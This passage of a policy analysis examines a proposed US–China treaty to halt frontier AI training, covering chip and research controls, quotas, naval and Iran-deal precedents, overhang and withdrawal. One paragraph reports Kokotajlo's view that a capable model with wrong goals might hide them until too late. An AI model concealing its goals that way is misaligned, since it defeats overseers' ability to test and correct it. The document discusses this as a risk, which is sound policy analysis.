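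The rule on chips would be a large improvement for China. Under current American export controls, officials review licence applications for chips such as the H200 case by case. The rule would replace these controls with a presumption of approval for Nvidia sales, though the chips would have to go to monitored sites and Washington would keep its veto. Beijing might value this less than outsiders expect, since it has already held back imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers.

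The rule on equipment would preserve China's main weakness. It covers transfers within a country as well as between countries, so if a Chinese company built a lithography machine for SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, the sale would need American consent. Beijing could likewise block a sale from an American toolmaker to an American factory, or from ASML to a factory in South Korea. Although the two vetoes are formally equal, they would restrict China more, because the United States' chip suppliers already have EUV machines and China doesn't.

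Under the rule, China could buy chips but not the means to make them. If the United States stopped selling, China's imported chips would wear out within a few years, while the factories supplying the United States would keep running. The short life of chips, which the drafters use to argue for the rule, is therefore also Beijing's best argument against it.

China could use its own veto to bargain, for example by approving new ASML machines for TSMC or Samsung only if SMIC also received some. This would work best if the leader's suppliers were expanding quickly. Under a tight production cap, they would need few new machines, so China would have much less to withhold. A cap would slow the American build-up but weaken China's leverage to escape its dependence.

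### A stop to research on better chips

Article VIII also restricts research on better ways to fabricate AI chips and their components, and on the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The CTB's research division would classify research as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under national monitoring. Countries would have to stop prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it.

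Scher and colleagues want to prevent new ways of making chips that inspectors can't track, since monitoring depends on production being difficult and concentrated. They also point out that a secret data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide.

The restriction on design would affect Nvidia most, because it would end the regular improvements that keep its products ahead. The restriction on fabrication would affect China most. TSMC could keep using a process that fits about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as SMIC's best, while SMIC would need research to match that density. China's prototype EUV machine would need even more research.

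The draft does not define an advance, and much depends on the definition. If it means an advance on the best technology anywhere, SMIC could repeat what TSMC has already done. If it means an advance on what a particular factory can do, the treaty would keep China several years behind TSMC. Scher and colleagues are worried about chips that escape tracking, and a new Chinese process inside an inspected factory would not necessarily create that problem. The second definition would still appeal to them because a country that had mastered the whole chipmaking process would be harder to stop if it left the treaty.

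### Dividing a cap between countries

Article VI sets no national shares, so a cap on total chip production would leave the hardest question, how to divide the permitted chips among countries, to the Executive Council or to whoever could pay most. American companies would probably win an open auction, since they already own most of the world's AI computing power.

If a cap allowed four million H100-equivalents a year, all of them went to the United States and China, and each chip lasted five years, the two countries would eventually hold 20 million between them. The table shows how long each country would need, using its whole stock, for a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's under four ways of dividing the output.

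| Basis for the shares | China's yearly quota | China's stock after five years | Time China would need | Time the United States would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 0.15 million | 0.7 million | 26 months | 4 weeks |
| Present stocks in each country | 0.5 million | 2.4 million | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 5 to 3 | 1.5 million | 7.5 million | 11 weeks | 7 weeks |
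| Equal shares | 2 million | 10 million | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

Shares based on output would leave China with less than it has now. Shares based on current stocks would roughly preserve its position, which is better for China than the unrestricted build-up it now faces. Nearly equal shares would require the United States to accept a much shorter Chinese breakout time.

Negotiators would also have to decide which country's quota each chip counts toward. Most American-designed chips are made in Taiwan, so quotas based on where chips are made would give Taiwan the largest share and the United States very little. Quotas could instead be based on the country where the chips end up, which matters more for breakout, or on the owner's nationality.

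Some American analysts already want to manage the ratio of American to Chinese computing power without a treaty. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, argue that export rules should protect the American lead in total computing power instead of keeping the chips China can buy a generation behind. A treaty with national shares would require China to agree to a specific size for that lead.

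### The Washington Naval Treaty

A weaker power has agreed to such a number before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that all three abandon their building programmes and scrap ships he listed by name.

The resulting treaty, reproduced in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The 5:5:3 ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan also applied to aircraft carriers.

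The parties had to make surplus ships unfit for war within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen. They could sink a ship, break it up or turn it into a target. According to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, the limits required the five countries to scrap more than 1.6 million tons. The United States gave up the most, much of it in unfinished ships. The Americans initially kept 18 capital ships, the British 22 and the Japanese 10.

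Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which they considered the minimum needed to defend the country. American codebreakers learned from Tokyo's telegrams that it would settle for 60. But Japan also had good reasons to accept. The head of its delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the treaty would reduce the American fleet and the threat it posed in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku later defended the ratio, arguing that Japan could not win a building race with the United States. *Washington Naval Treaty*, an online history, quotes him as calling the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

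In exchange for the lower ceiling, Japan got limits on American and British bases. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval facilities in the Philippines, Guam, the Aleutian Islands and Hong Kong, along with several Japanese island groups, but exempted Hawaii and Singapore. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would have had no strong base near Japan, so a Japanese fleet with 60 per cent of the American tonnage was much stronger in its own waters than the ratio suggests. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, concludes that the article made Japan the dominant military power in the region.

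The limits on capital ships shifted competition to other kinds of warship. These could be no larger than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches, but countries could build as many as they liked. All five navies soon built cruisers of that size. France had accepted its low ceiling for battleships partly because it won concessions on cruisers and submarines. The treaty also let each country convert into aircraft carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan's two conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

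There were no inspectors, and some countries cheated on tonnage. Italy's heavy cruisers were well above 10,000 tons, as the British discovered when one of them, *Gorizia*, had to use a dock in Gibraltar in 1936. Japan declared its *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although they were considerably heavier. Japan built them with 6.1-inch guns and replaced these with 8-inch guns after the limits lapsed.

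A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed part of the gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the halt on new capital ships to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan gained parity in submarines and about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers regarded this as a humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few months after the signing.

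In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It demanded equality in the talks on a successor treaty, did not get it and walked out in January 1936. The limits lapsed at the end of that year. In November 1937 Japan began to build *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons that it had started designing while the limit of 35,000 tons was still in force.

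### Would unequal shares work for chips?

The Washington Naval Treaty shows that a government may accept a lower ceiling than its rival's, as Japan did, when it expects to fall even further behind without a treaty. China is in that position as long as American companies add chips many times faster than Chinese companies do. The naval treaty also shows that a leading country can accept real cuts, since the United States gave up a fleet that would probably have become the world's largest. Japan and the United States both saved money, and the limits on battleships lasted almost fifteen years.

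In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, Japan accepted a limit of 60 per cent of American tonnage in capital ships. China has about a seventh of the American stock of chips, so a limit that reflected the present balance would look far more humiliating, while a limit of 60 per cent would greatly reduce the United States' relative strength. Japan could accept a smaller fleet partly because it could still dominate the waters near home. A model is equally capable wherever developers train it, so the United States would have to offer China something other than a regional advantage.

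Japan also built its own ships, so it could leave and expand its navy if it disliked the terms, which it did. Under MIRI's rules, China would depend on foreign chips and on American consent for new factories, so its exit would be less threatening for some years. This dependence makes the treaty safer for the United States but gives China a stronger reason to refuse it than Japan had.

Chips also age much faster than ships. A navy could normally replace a battleship only after twenty years, which gave countries time to get used to the agreed ratio. Most of a country's AI chips would need replacing within about five years, so countries could reopen the argument over quotas with every generation. Chips are also easier to hide. Japan needed a dry dock and years of work to build the battleship *Yamato*, while smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips in ordinary freight.

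As with the rush into cruisers, a treaty that restricted data-centre chips might lead designers to put more computing power into graphics cards for personal computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis. MIRI's definition of an AI chip includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose, and its draft allows for restrictions on consumer chips if they become good at training. That would close the loophole but bring millions more devices under the treaty.

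### Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so a limit on production would not work without Taiwan. Beijing claims the island as part of China, and few governments recognise it as a state. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty whose governing council has China as one of its two members.

If the parties left Taiwan out, Article VI would treat it as a non-party, with a presumption against selling ASML's machines to TSMC or Nvidia's chips back to Taiwanese customers. TSMC, on which most of the world's AI chips depend, could not expand without special permission.

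Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear industry. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare that it would follow the AI treaty's rules and admit inspectors to its chip factories.

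The nuclear precedent suggests the legal form could work, since Beijing has tolerated it for decades. Inspections alone may not have been enough, however. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA revealed a secret weapons programme. American pressure succeeded because Taiwan relied on the United States for its security, and that reliance would also help Washington enforce limits on TSMC.

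Chip inspections would be harder for both sides to accept. China is only one of many countries on the IAEA's board, but it would have a veto over the CTB. It could use its veto to block equipment for TSMC, or to ask for Chinese inspectors in factories whose methods would be valuable to SMIC. Taipei might insist that inspectors come only from third countries. Many people in Taiwan also believe that foreign dependence on TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack, so they would have reason to fear a cap or halt that reduced that dependence.

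### Effects on phones, cars and science

Monitoring AI chips need not disrupt the rest of the chip industry much. If Anyone Builds It, the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, carries a version of MIRI's treaty. It argues that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips, because AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A cap on AI chips might even help phone makers, because memory companies could shift capacity from HBM to ordinary memory.

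Cars are a harder case. Most of the chips in a car are simple, but computers for automated driving have circuits designed to run neural networks. A few dozen of the most powerful of these computers in one warehouse might exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, depending on how the annex defined an AI chip. The CTB could authorise exceptions for training self-driving systems, but carmakers would also need a rule for the hardware.

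The treaty would directly affect scientific computing, because the draft lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster. Researchers could keep simulating the climate or new materials in monitored facilities, but under a cap they would compete with AI companies for replacement chips. Inspectors might be able to separate scientific computing from AI training by restricting numerical precision. Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a supercomputer that was fast only at high precision would be much less useful for training.

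The research restrictions could affect more products than the monitoring would. TSMC uses its newest processes for phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips, and an improvement developed for one usually helps the other. If Article VIII stopped work on denser transistors because they could go into AI chips, it would also slow the improvement of phones, laptops and medical scanners. The CTB could avoid much of this slowdown by classing such work as controlled instead of prohibited, but factories would then keep learning how to make better AI chips.

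## How long could the restrictions last, and what happens when they end?

Proposals for slowing or stopping frontier training range from a delay of a few weeks to a halt of several decades. The length matters because better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed limit, while chips and knowledge accumulate for use when training resumes. Before signing, each government would want to know who is likely to be ahead when that happens and how easily either side could withdraw from the treaty before then.

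### How much time the proposals ask for

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic chose on its own to postpone pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors.

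Amodei's larger hope is for an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. He thinks researchers could use that time well now, but doubts they could have in 2023, when campaigners first proposed a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

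In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project also presents as a recommendation, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In the scenario, capabilities keep growing until the mid-2030s, when developers pause at systems that outperform top human experts.

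His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained the length of the pause in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A capable model with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late to act, so developers can't simply test for failures and fix them as they go. He expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to start again with a different design. Even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research, so he counts on aligned AIs to help with it. If the problem remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

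*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, is designed to solve the problem of extinction risk "for at least 20 years", according to ControlAI's summary. National laws and institutions would prevent anyone from building superintelligence during that time. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing the arrangement, and scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and build AI that is safe by design.

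MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades", and their Appendix C describes six stages. The United States and China build trust in the first two, negotiate limits and test inspection methods in the third, and bring the treaty into force in the fourth. In the fifth, the world works on alignment, economic disruption, misuse and the concentration of power. In the sixth, developers build superintelligence. Appendix C includes no test for deciding when these problems are solved, and the United States and China must both agree to any amendment.

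| Proposal | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own delay | At least six weeks | The company's judgement |
| Amodei's pacing | An extra year or two | No fixed point, since training continues throughout |
| *AI 2040* | About a decade | A solution to alignment |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years | Progress on the science of controllable AI |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited, potentially decades | American and Chinese agreement |

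### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, which people usually round to threefold.

If training efficiency triples every year, a run in t years will match one 3^t times larger today, or 243 times larger after five years. A run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, about half the size of Grok 4's run. To keep the ceiling's original effect, the treaty's technical agency would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, a size that requires no permission under the present draft.

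The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken at the same rate. To have the same effect after two years, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about 1.8 (16 ÷ 9), and inspectors would be looking for individual workstations. After five years, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do in three days what would take it two years now.

These figures are very sensitive to the rate. Ho and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the gain over five years could be from 20-fold to 4,100-fold. Later estimates vary even more. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the yearly gain had reached about fourfold. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, who helped write MIRI's draft, argued in a tentative analysis that it might be as high as 60-fold for developers matching capabilities that others had already reached. At that rate, a run at MIRI's ceiling could match Grok 4 after about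 18 months.

The average rate of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to any particular five years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Algorithms could therefore improve little for several years before a single discovery removed much of a treaty's effect.

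Under MIRI's draft, the technical agency would test models trained within the limits to learn what each size of training run can now achieve. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable. It could then lower the thresholds, unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

Scher and colleagues defend requiring consensus because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax it. But a veto can also block a lower threshold, and a fixed threshold becomes looser every year. A deadlock would therefore help whichever country wanted weaker limits. Negotiators could reverse this by writing automatic reductions into the treaty, for example cutting the threshold by two-thirds each year unless both countries agreed to keep it unchanged.

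### Restricting research

Slower algorithmic progress would make the thresholds last longer. If the yearly gain in efficiency fell from threefold to 1.3-fold, a training run at the ceiling after five years would match one that used 3.7 times as much compute at the start, instead of 243 times. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as training.

Limits on training would by themselves slow research somewhat, because many improvements only help in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that, for models at the scale of 10^16 FLOP, all algorithmic innovations combined gave perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from better hardware. But researchers can also make important discoveries with small runs. In 2017, the inventors of the transformer reported using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP for their larger model, less than 1/400 of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's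 monitoring would begin.

The draft's main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher produces it. For AI, each country would empower a domestic agency to enforce the research rules, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. MIRI also cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. AI researchers would need something similar if a treaty ended their careers.

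Kokotajlo's team prefers nearly the opposite. Its plan would have companies publish how they train their models, so that outside researchers could find dangerous practices and other countries could see that nobody was racing. In the online discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project side answered a call for secrecy by saying that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out a problem with having American and Chinese officials watch each other's closed laboratories. If a laboratory found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn the method, and each could use it without the other noticing.

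Supporters of restrictions answer that publication would be worse, since everyone would then have the method. They also argue that free sharing has driven most progress in the field, including the spread of the transformer, so stopping it would greatly slow further progress. That is plausible, but whiteboard research leaves far less evidence than a data centre, and inspectors would probably not catch a government that let a few trusted scientists continue.

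One participant suggested leaving algorithms unrestricted and limiting the supply of computation much more severely, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years. At the historical rate, however, algorithms would improve 14-million-fold in 15 years, so the proposal could work only if a shortage of chips slowed algorithmic research to a small fraction of its usual speed.

### What accumulates during a pause

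Overhang is capacity that builds up while developers can't use it for training, allowing a sudden advance when they can. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year for five years, it would grow 32-fold. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, developers could increase the effective computation in their largest runs about 7,800-fold (32 × 243) when the restrictions ended.

A treaty that capped chips or slowed research would leave a much smaller jump when it ended. The table illustrates successful research restrictions with an algorithmic gain of 1.3-fold per year.

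| During a five-year pause | Growth in chips | Growth in algorithms | Available jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 32-fold | 243-fold | 7,776-fold |
| Research restrictions work, chip-making is free | 32-fold | 3.7-fold | 119-fold |
| Chip stocks stay constant, research is free | None | 243-fold | 243-fold |
| Chip stocks stay constant and research restrictions work | None | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |

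Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models, so a pause would slow hardware growth even without a production cap. But they would keep buying chips for inference, and most of those can also be used for training. User demand could therefore create a large overhang even if no government planned one.

Much of this growth would also happen without a treaty, but developers would then use it gradually, and people could study each model before the next. After a pause, developers could skip several generations at once, although they would first need time to connect their data centres and regain practice in running large jobs. The parties could slow the return by raising the ceiling in steps. If it tripled every six months, the 7,800-fold increase would take about four years. Both governments would have to keep obeying the treaty while it was winding down.

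A sudden collapse would not allow such steps. Kokotajlo estimates that if a deal broke down, the countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. *Plan A by AI 2040* calls this accumulation "dry tinder". Without a deal, a shortage of chips might prevent AI from rapidly improving itself. A deal that allowed years of chip-making and then failed could remove that safeguard, so a broken pause might be more dangerous than having no pause at all.

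Kokotajlo proposes destroying every data centre built after the deal if it breaks down. If the total number of chips doubled every year for five years, those data centres would hold 97 per cent of them. By then much of the economy might depend on these centres, so each government would have strong reasons to refuse to destroy its own, especially if it suspected that the other would refuse too. His scenario also relies mainly on growing computing power while the parties hold back algorithms, so, as one reader noted, a breakthrough in algorithms would have far more hardware to run on. MIRI's proposal limits chips and restricts research, which leaves less to dispose of in a crisis but is much more burdensome while the treaty lasts.

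### Which length each side would want

If a pause ended now, the United States would have better models and about seven times as many chips as China, but a long pause could change that.

A treaty could stop training but not chip-making. If the American stock of chips doubled every year and China's tripled, the ratio of American to Chinese chips would fall from 7 to 1 to about 3 to 1 after two years. The countries would be level after 4.8 years, and after ten years China would have about eight times as many chips as the United States. If both governments expected this, the American government would want a pause of two or three years and the Chinese government would want a decade. If American companies kept adding chips faster than Chinese companies, as they do now, the Chinese government would want the pause to end soon, before the gap grew.

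Controls on chip-making would change these preferences again. Under MIRI's rules, China would need American consent to equip new advanced factories, so a long treaty would prolong its dependence. A short treaty would burden China less but give the United States less protection against a Chinese chip industry that expanded as soon as the rules lapsed.

Amodei's preferred length, an extra year or two, suits a country in the lead because it is about as long as the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. If the real lead is only the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured on hacking tasks, the United States could not take that much extra time on its own without falling behind.

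A fixed end date also encourages both countries to prepare for it. During the last year or two, they could buy chips, prepare data and plan large runs without training anything. An uncertain end would make these preparations less attractive, since the chips might be obsolete by the time anyone could train with them. However, the country that was behind might see an open-ended treaty as a permanent limit, even if the text set conditions for ending it.

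### Renewal, review and withdrawal

If the parties can't agree on the next step, a treaty with a fixed term ends, so either country can end the limits by refusing to renew them. New START, for example, had a ten-year term, could be extended once for up to five years, and then expired. A treaty without a fixed term continues, which lets either country keep the limits in place by refusing to change them.

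The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This meant that states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers had not disarmed, and many of them have since complained about the lack of disarmament. China could lose leverage in a similar way if it agreed to extend an AI treaty before the United States had relaxed its export controls.

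Members of the NPT also meet every five years to review it. They have never amended it, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document. Under MIRI's draft, members would hold review conferences every three years because AI changes quickly, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even this may be too slow. At the historical rate, algorithms would improve 27-fold between conferences, so the technical agency would make most of the adjustments to thresholds.

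A country could leave MIRI's treaty if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Many arms control treaties also let the departing government judge this for itself. The country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing country would have to move its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to sites the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues write that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they could readily find in earlier treaties. Other countries could still act against the departing country if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

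A government that was leaving to train a larger model might refuse to comply. The rule could also deter a cautious government from joining, since it could never leave with its AI industry intact. If the United States or China were leaving, it would also have a veto on the Council that approves where the chips go.

Governments can leave arms control treaties, even after ratifying them. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and United Nations sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. The United States left the INF missile treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although both countries had ratified it and it had no end date.

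Scher and colleagues therefore suggest stronger options the parties could add. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working. The parties could also place important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if a party left. These measures would make an open exit much harder, but an opponent might also use them during an unrelated crisis.

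### The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran

In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The agreement placed limits on Iran's nuclear program that expired at different times. American officials estimated at the time that Iran needed two or three months to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, a period known as breakout time. The agreement aimed to keep breakout time above a year for at least a decade, though it would shrink as the limits expired.

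Iran reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. In January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed these steps, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

Iran would not accept permanent limits on enrichment, so the negotiators made the limits expire at different times. Inspectors would keep watching important parts of the programme after Iran was free to expand it.

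| Restriction | Length |
|---|---|
| Iran uses only 5,060 older centrifuges to enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Iran enriches uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keeps no more than 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Inspectors monitor the production of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Inspectors monitor the supply of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Iran does not build nuclear weapons | Permanent |

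President Obama acknowledged the weakness of this schedule in an April 2015 interview with NPR. By years 13 to 15, he said, Iran would have advanced centrifuges and its breakout time might be close to zero. Supporters replied that the world would have gained more than a decade and much better knowledge of the Iranian programme. Critics, including the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legally build a large enrichment industry.

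In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement. Inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but he objected to the expiry dates, among other things. The agreement was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified, and it didn't require notice before withdrawal. American sanctions returned within six months. They could also penalize foreign companies that did business with Iran, so the European governments that stayed in the agreement could not give Iran much of the trade it had expected.

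Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. By April 2021 it had restricted inspections and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. In February 2023, long before the main limits were due to expire, a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, down from the year that the negotiators had secured.

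The agreement did have an unusual way to restore sanctions. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating it, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions. The United States tried to use this procedure in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement.

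In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany started the process to restore sanctions in August, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the restored sanctions and declared that the agreement's remaining limits had ended on 18 October 2025, the tenth anniversary of its adoption.

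An AI treaty could copy the different durations by requiring inspectors to track chips for decades while the parties reviewed the training ceiling every year or two. The parties would then not lose the limits and the information from inspections at the same time. The treaty could also copy the automatic penalty, which would get around the American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft by taking effect unless everyone agreed to stop it.

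Withdrawal from an AI treaty would be harder to manage than withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement. The United States could leave the Iran agreement without giving up any weapons, and Iran then needed years to reduce its breakout time from a year to 12 days. If an AI treaty left existing data centres in place, the largest American site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's within about five days of the government's decision to leave.

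## What could compensate states that give up more?

The United States would lose its lead under a common ceiling on training, and China would lose its chance to catch up under a freeze at present levels. Negotiators often compensate for unequal losses with side payments, which can be money, technology or a concession on another subject. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 in return for a limit on American and British bases in the Pacific.

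### Three claims to compensation

The United States, as the leader, could seek compensation for the strategic advantage its government would give up and for the data centres its companies had built partly for training runs the treaty forbids. China is the natural source of compensation for the lost advantage, since it gains what the United States loses. It would more plausibly offer concessions, such as guaranteed supplies of rare earths or wider access for inspectors, than cash. The companies would have to seek compensation from the American government.

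Even a partial payment could make a large difference. In the earlier illustration of relative gains, a common ceiling took 10 units from the United States and gave 10 to China, while a lower risk of disaster was worth G to each. If China hands over T units, the difference between their gains falls from 20 to 20 − 2T, and the United States should sign if

G > (10 − T)(1 + 2k),

where k measures how much it minds falling behind. With k at 1, a payment of 5 lowers the threshold from 30 to 15. The payment is worth 15 to the United States because it adds to American gains and also narrows the gap. It costs China only 5 if China cares solely about its own gain, but 15 if China minds its relative position just as much.

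The leading state would have to compensate the trailing state for giving up its chance to catch up. China has little need of American money. It would want access to chips, models or chip-making equipment, which the United States now withholds to stay ahead.

Most poorer states have no lead in AI to give up and little prospect of gaining one. They would be asking for a share of benefits they have not yet had, and the United States, China and their companies would have to provide it. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, argues that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, so the first countries to develop it may capture most of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) calls it a moral imperative to use those gains to raise incomes everywhere, and says this would also serve American security.

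*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two ways to think about sharing AI's benefits. One is that everyone should share the benefits because everyone bears some of the risk. The other is that sharing is one side of a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, which roughly compensates countries for their genetic resources. The choice matters for the poorest states, because under a deal, a country with nothing the leaders need can expect very little.

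### What the parties could pay with

Money is the safest payment because it adds no computing power directly, and it would also be affordable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies planned 77 per cent more capital spending in 2026 than in 2025, much of it for data centres. A 1 per cent levy on the $725 billion total would raise about $7 billion a year.

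Giving a country access to existing models is nearly as safe. People there use a model over the internet while its weights stay with the owner, although developers there might distil its answers into a model of their own. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. A treaty could offer access for the same reason, and inspectors would then have fewer large sites to watch. MIRI's draft makes no such offer. Under Article XIII, a country gets access to models it did not train only if their owner agrees.

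Rented computing lets the recipient choose which permitted models to run and adapt them to local needs. The chips stay in a monitored data centre, preferably in another country, and the host can disconnect a recipient that breaks the rules.

Chips are worth more to the recipient state when they are on its own territory, because a foreign government can't simply switch them off. This also makes them more dangerous to everyone else. The United States already uses chips as a bargaining tool, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) advises it to use them to strike deals with geopolitical swing states.

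Relaxing the current export controls would cost the United States no public money and would bring its companies new sales. China would gain more from permission to buy chip-making equipment than from permission to buy chips, but that concession would be the hardest for the United States to reverse.

A share in a joint project would give countries a say in the technology as well as its products. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based project that would distribute the benefits of its research among member states, including those that would otherwise be left out of the race. The "Frontier AI Collaborative" proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would pool money from its members and development programmes to buy or develop AI systems for people poorly served by commercial developers.

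Joint projects can also spread the technology they are meant to control. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Under the MAGIC proposal, the project would therefore screen its researchers for security risks and conflicts of interest, even though screening would make it less inclusive.

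A treaty that forbids frontier training would leave such a project little to do at first, unless the parties exempted it. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. A guaranteed share in that project could reassure China that the end of the treaty would not restart the race with China behind, but the treaty may not end for decades.

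| Payment | Who would value it most | Effect on the recipient's breakout time | Can the payer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Poorer states | Little, if chip sales are controlled | Future instalments only |
| Access to existing models | Poorer states | Little, apart from distillation | Yes, at once |
| Rented computing under supervision | Poorer states, and companies short of chips | Little, if the chips are abroad | Yes, at once |
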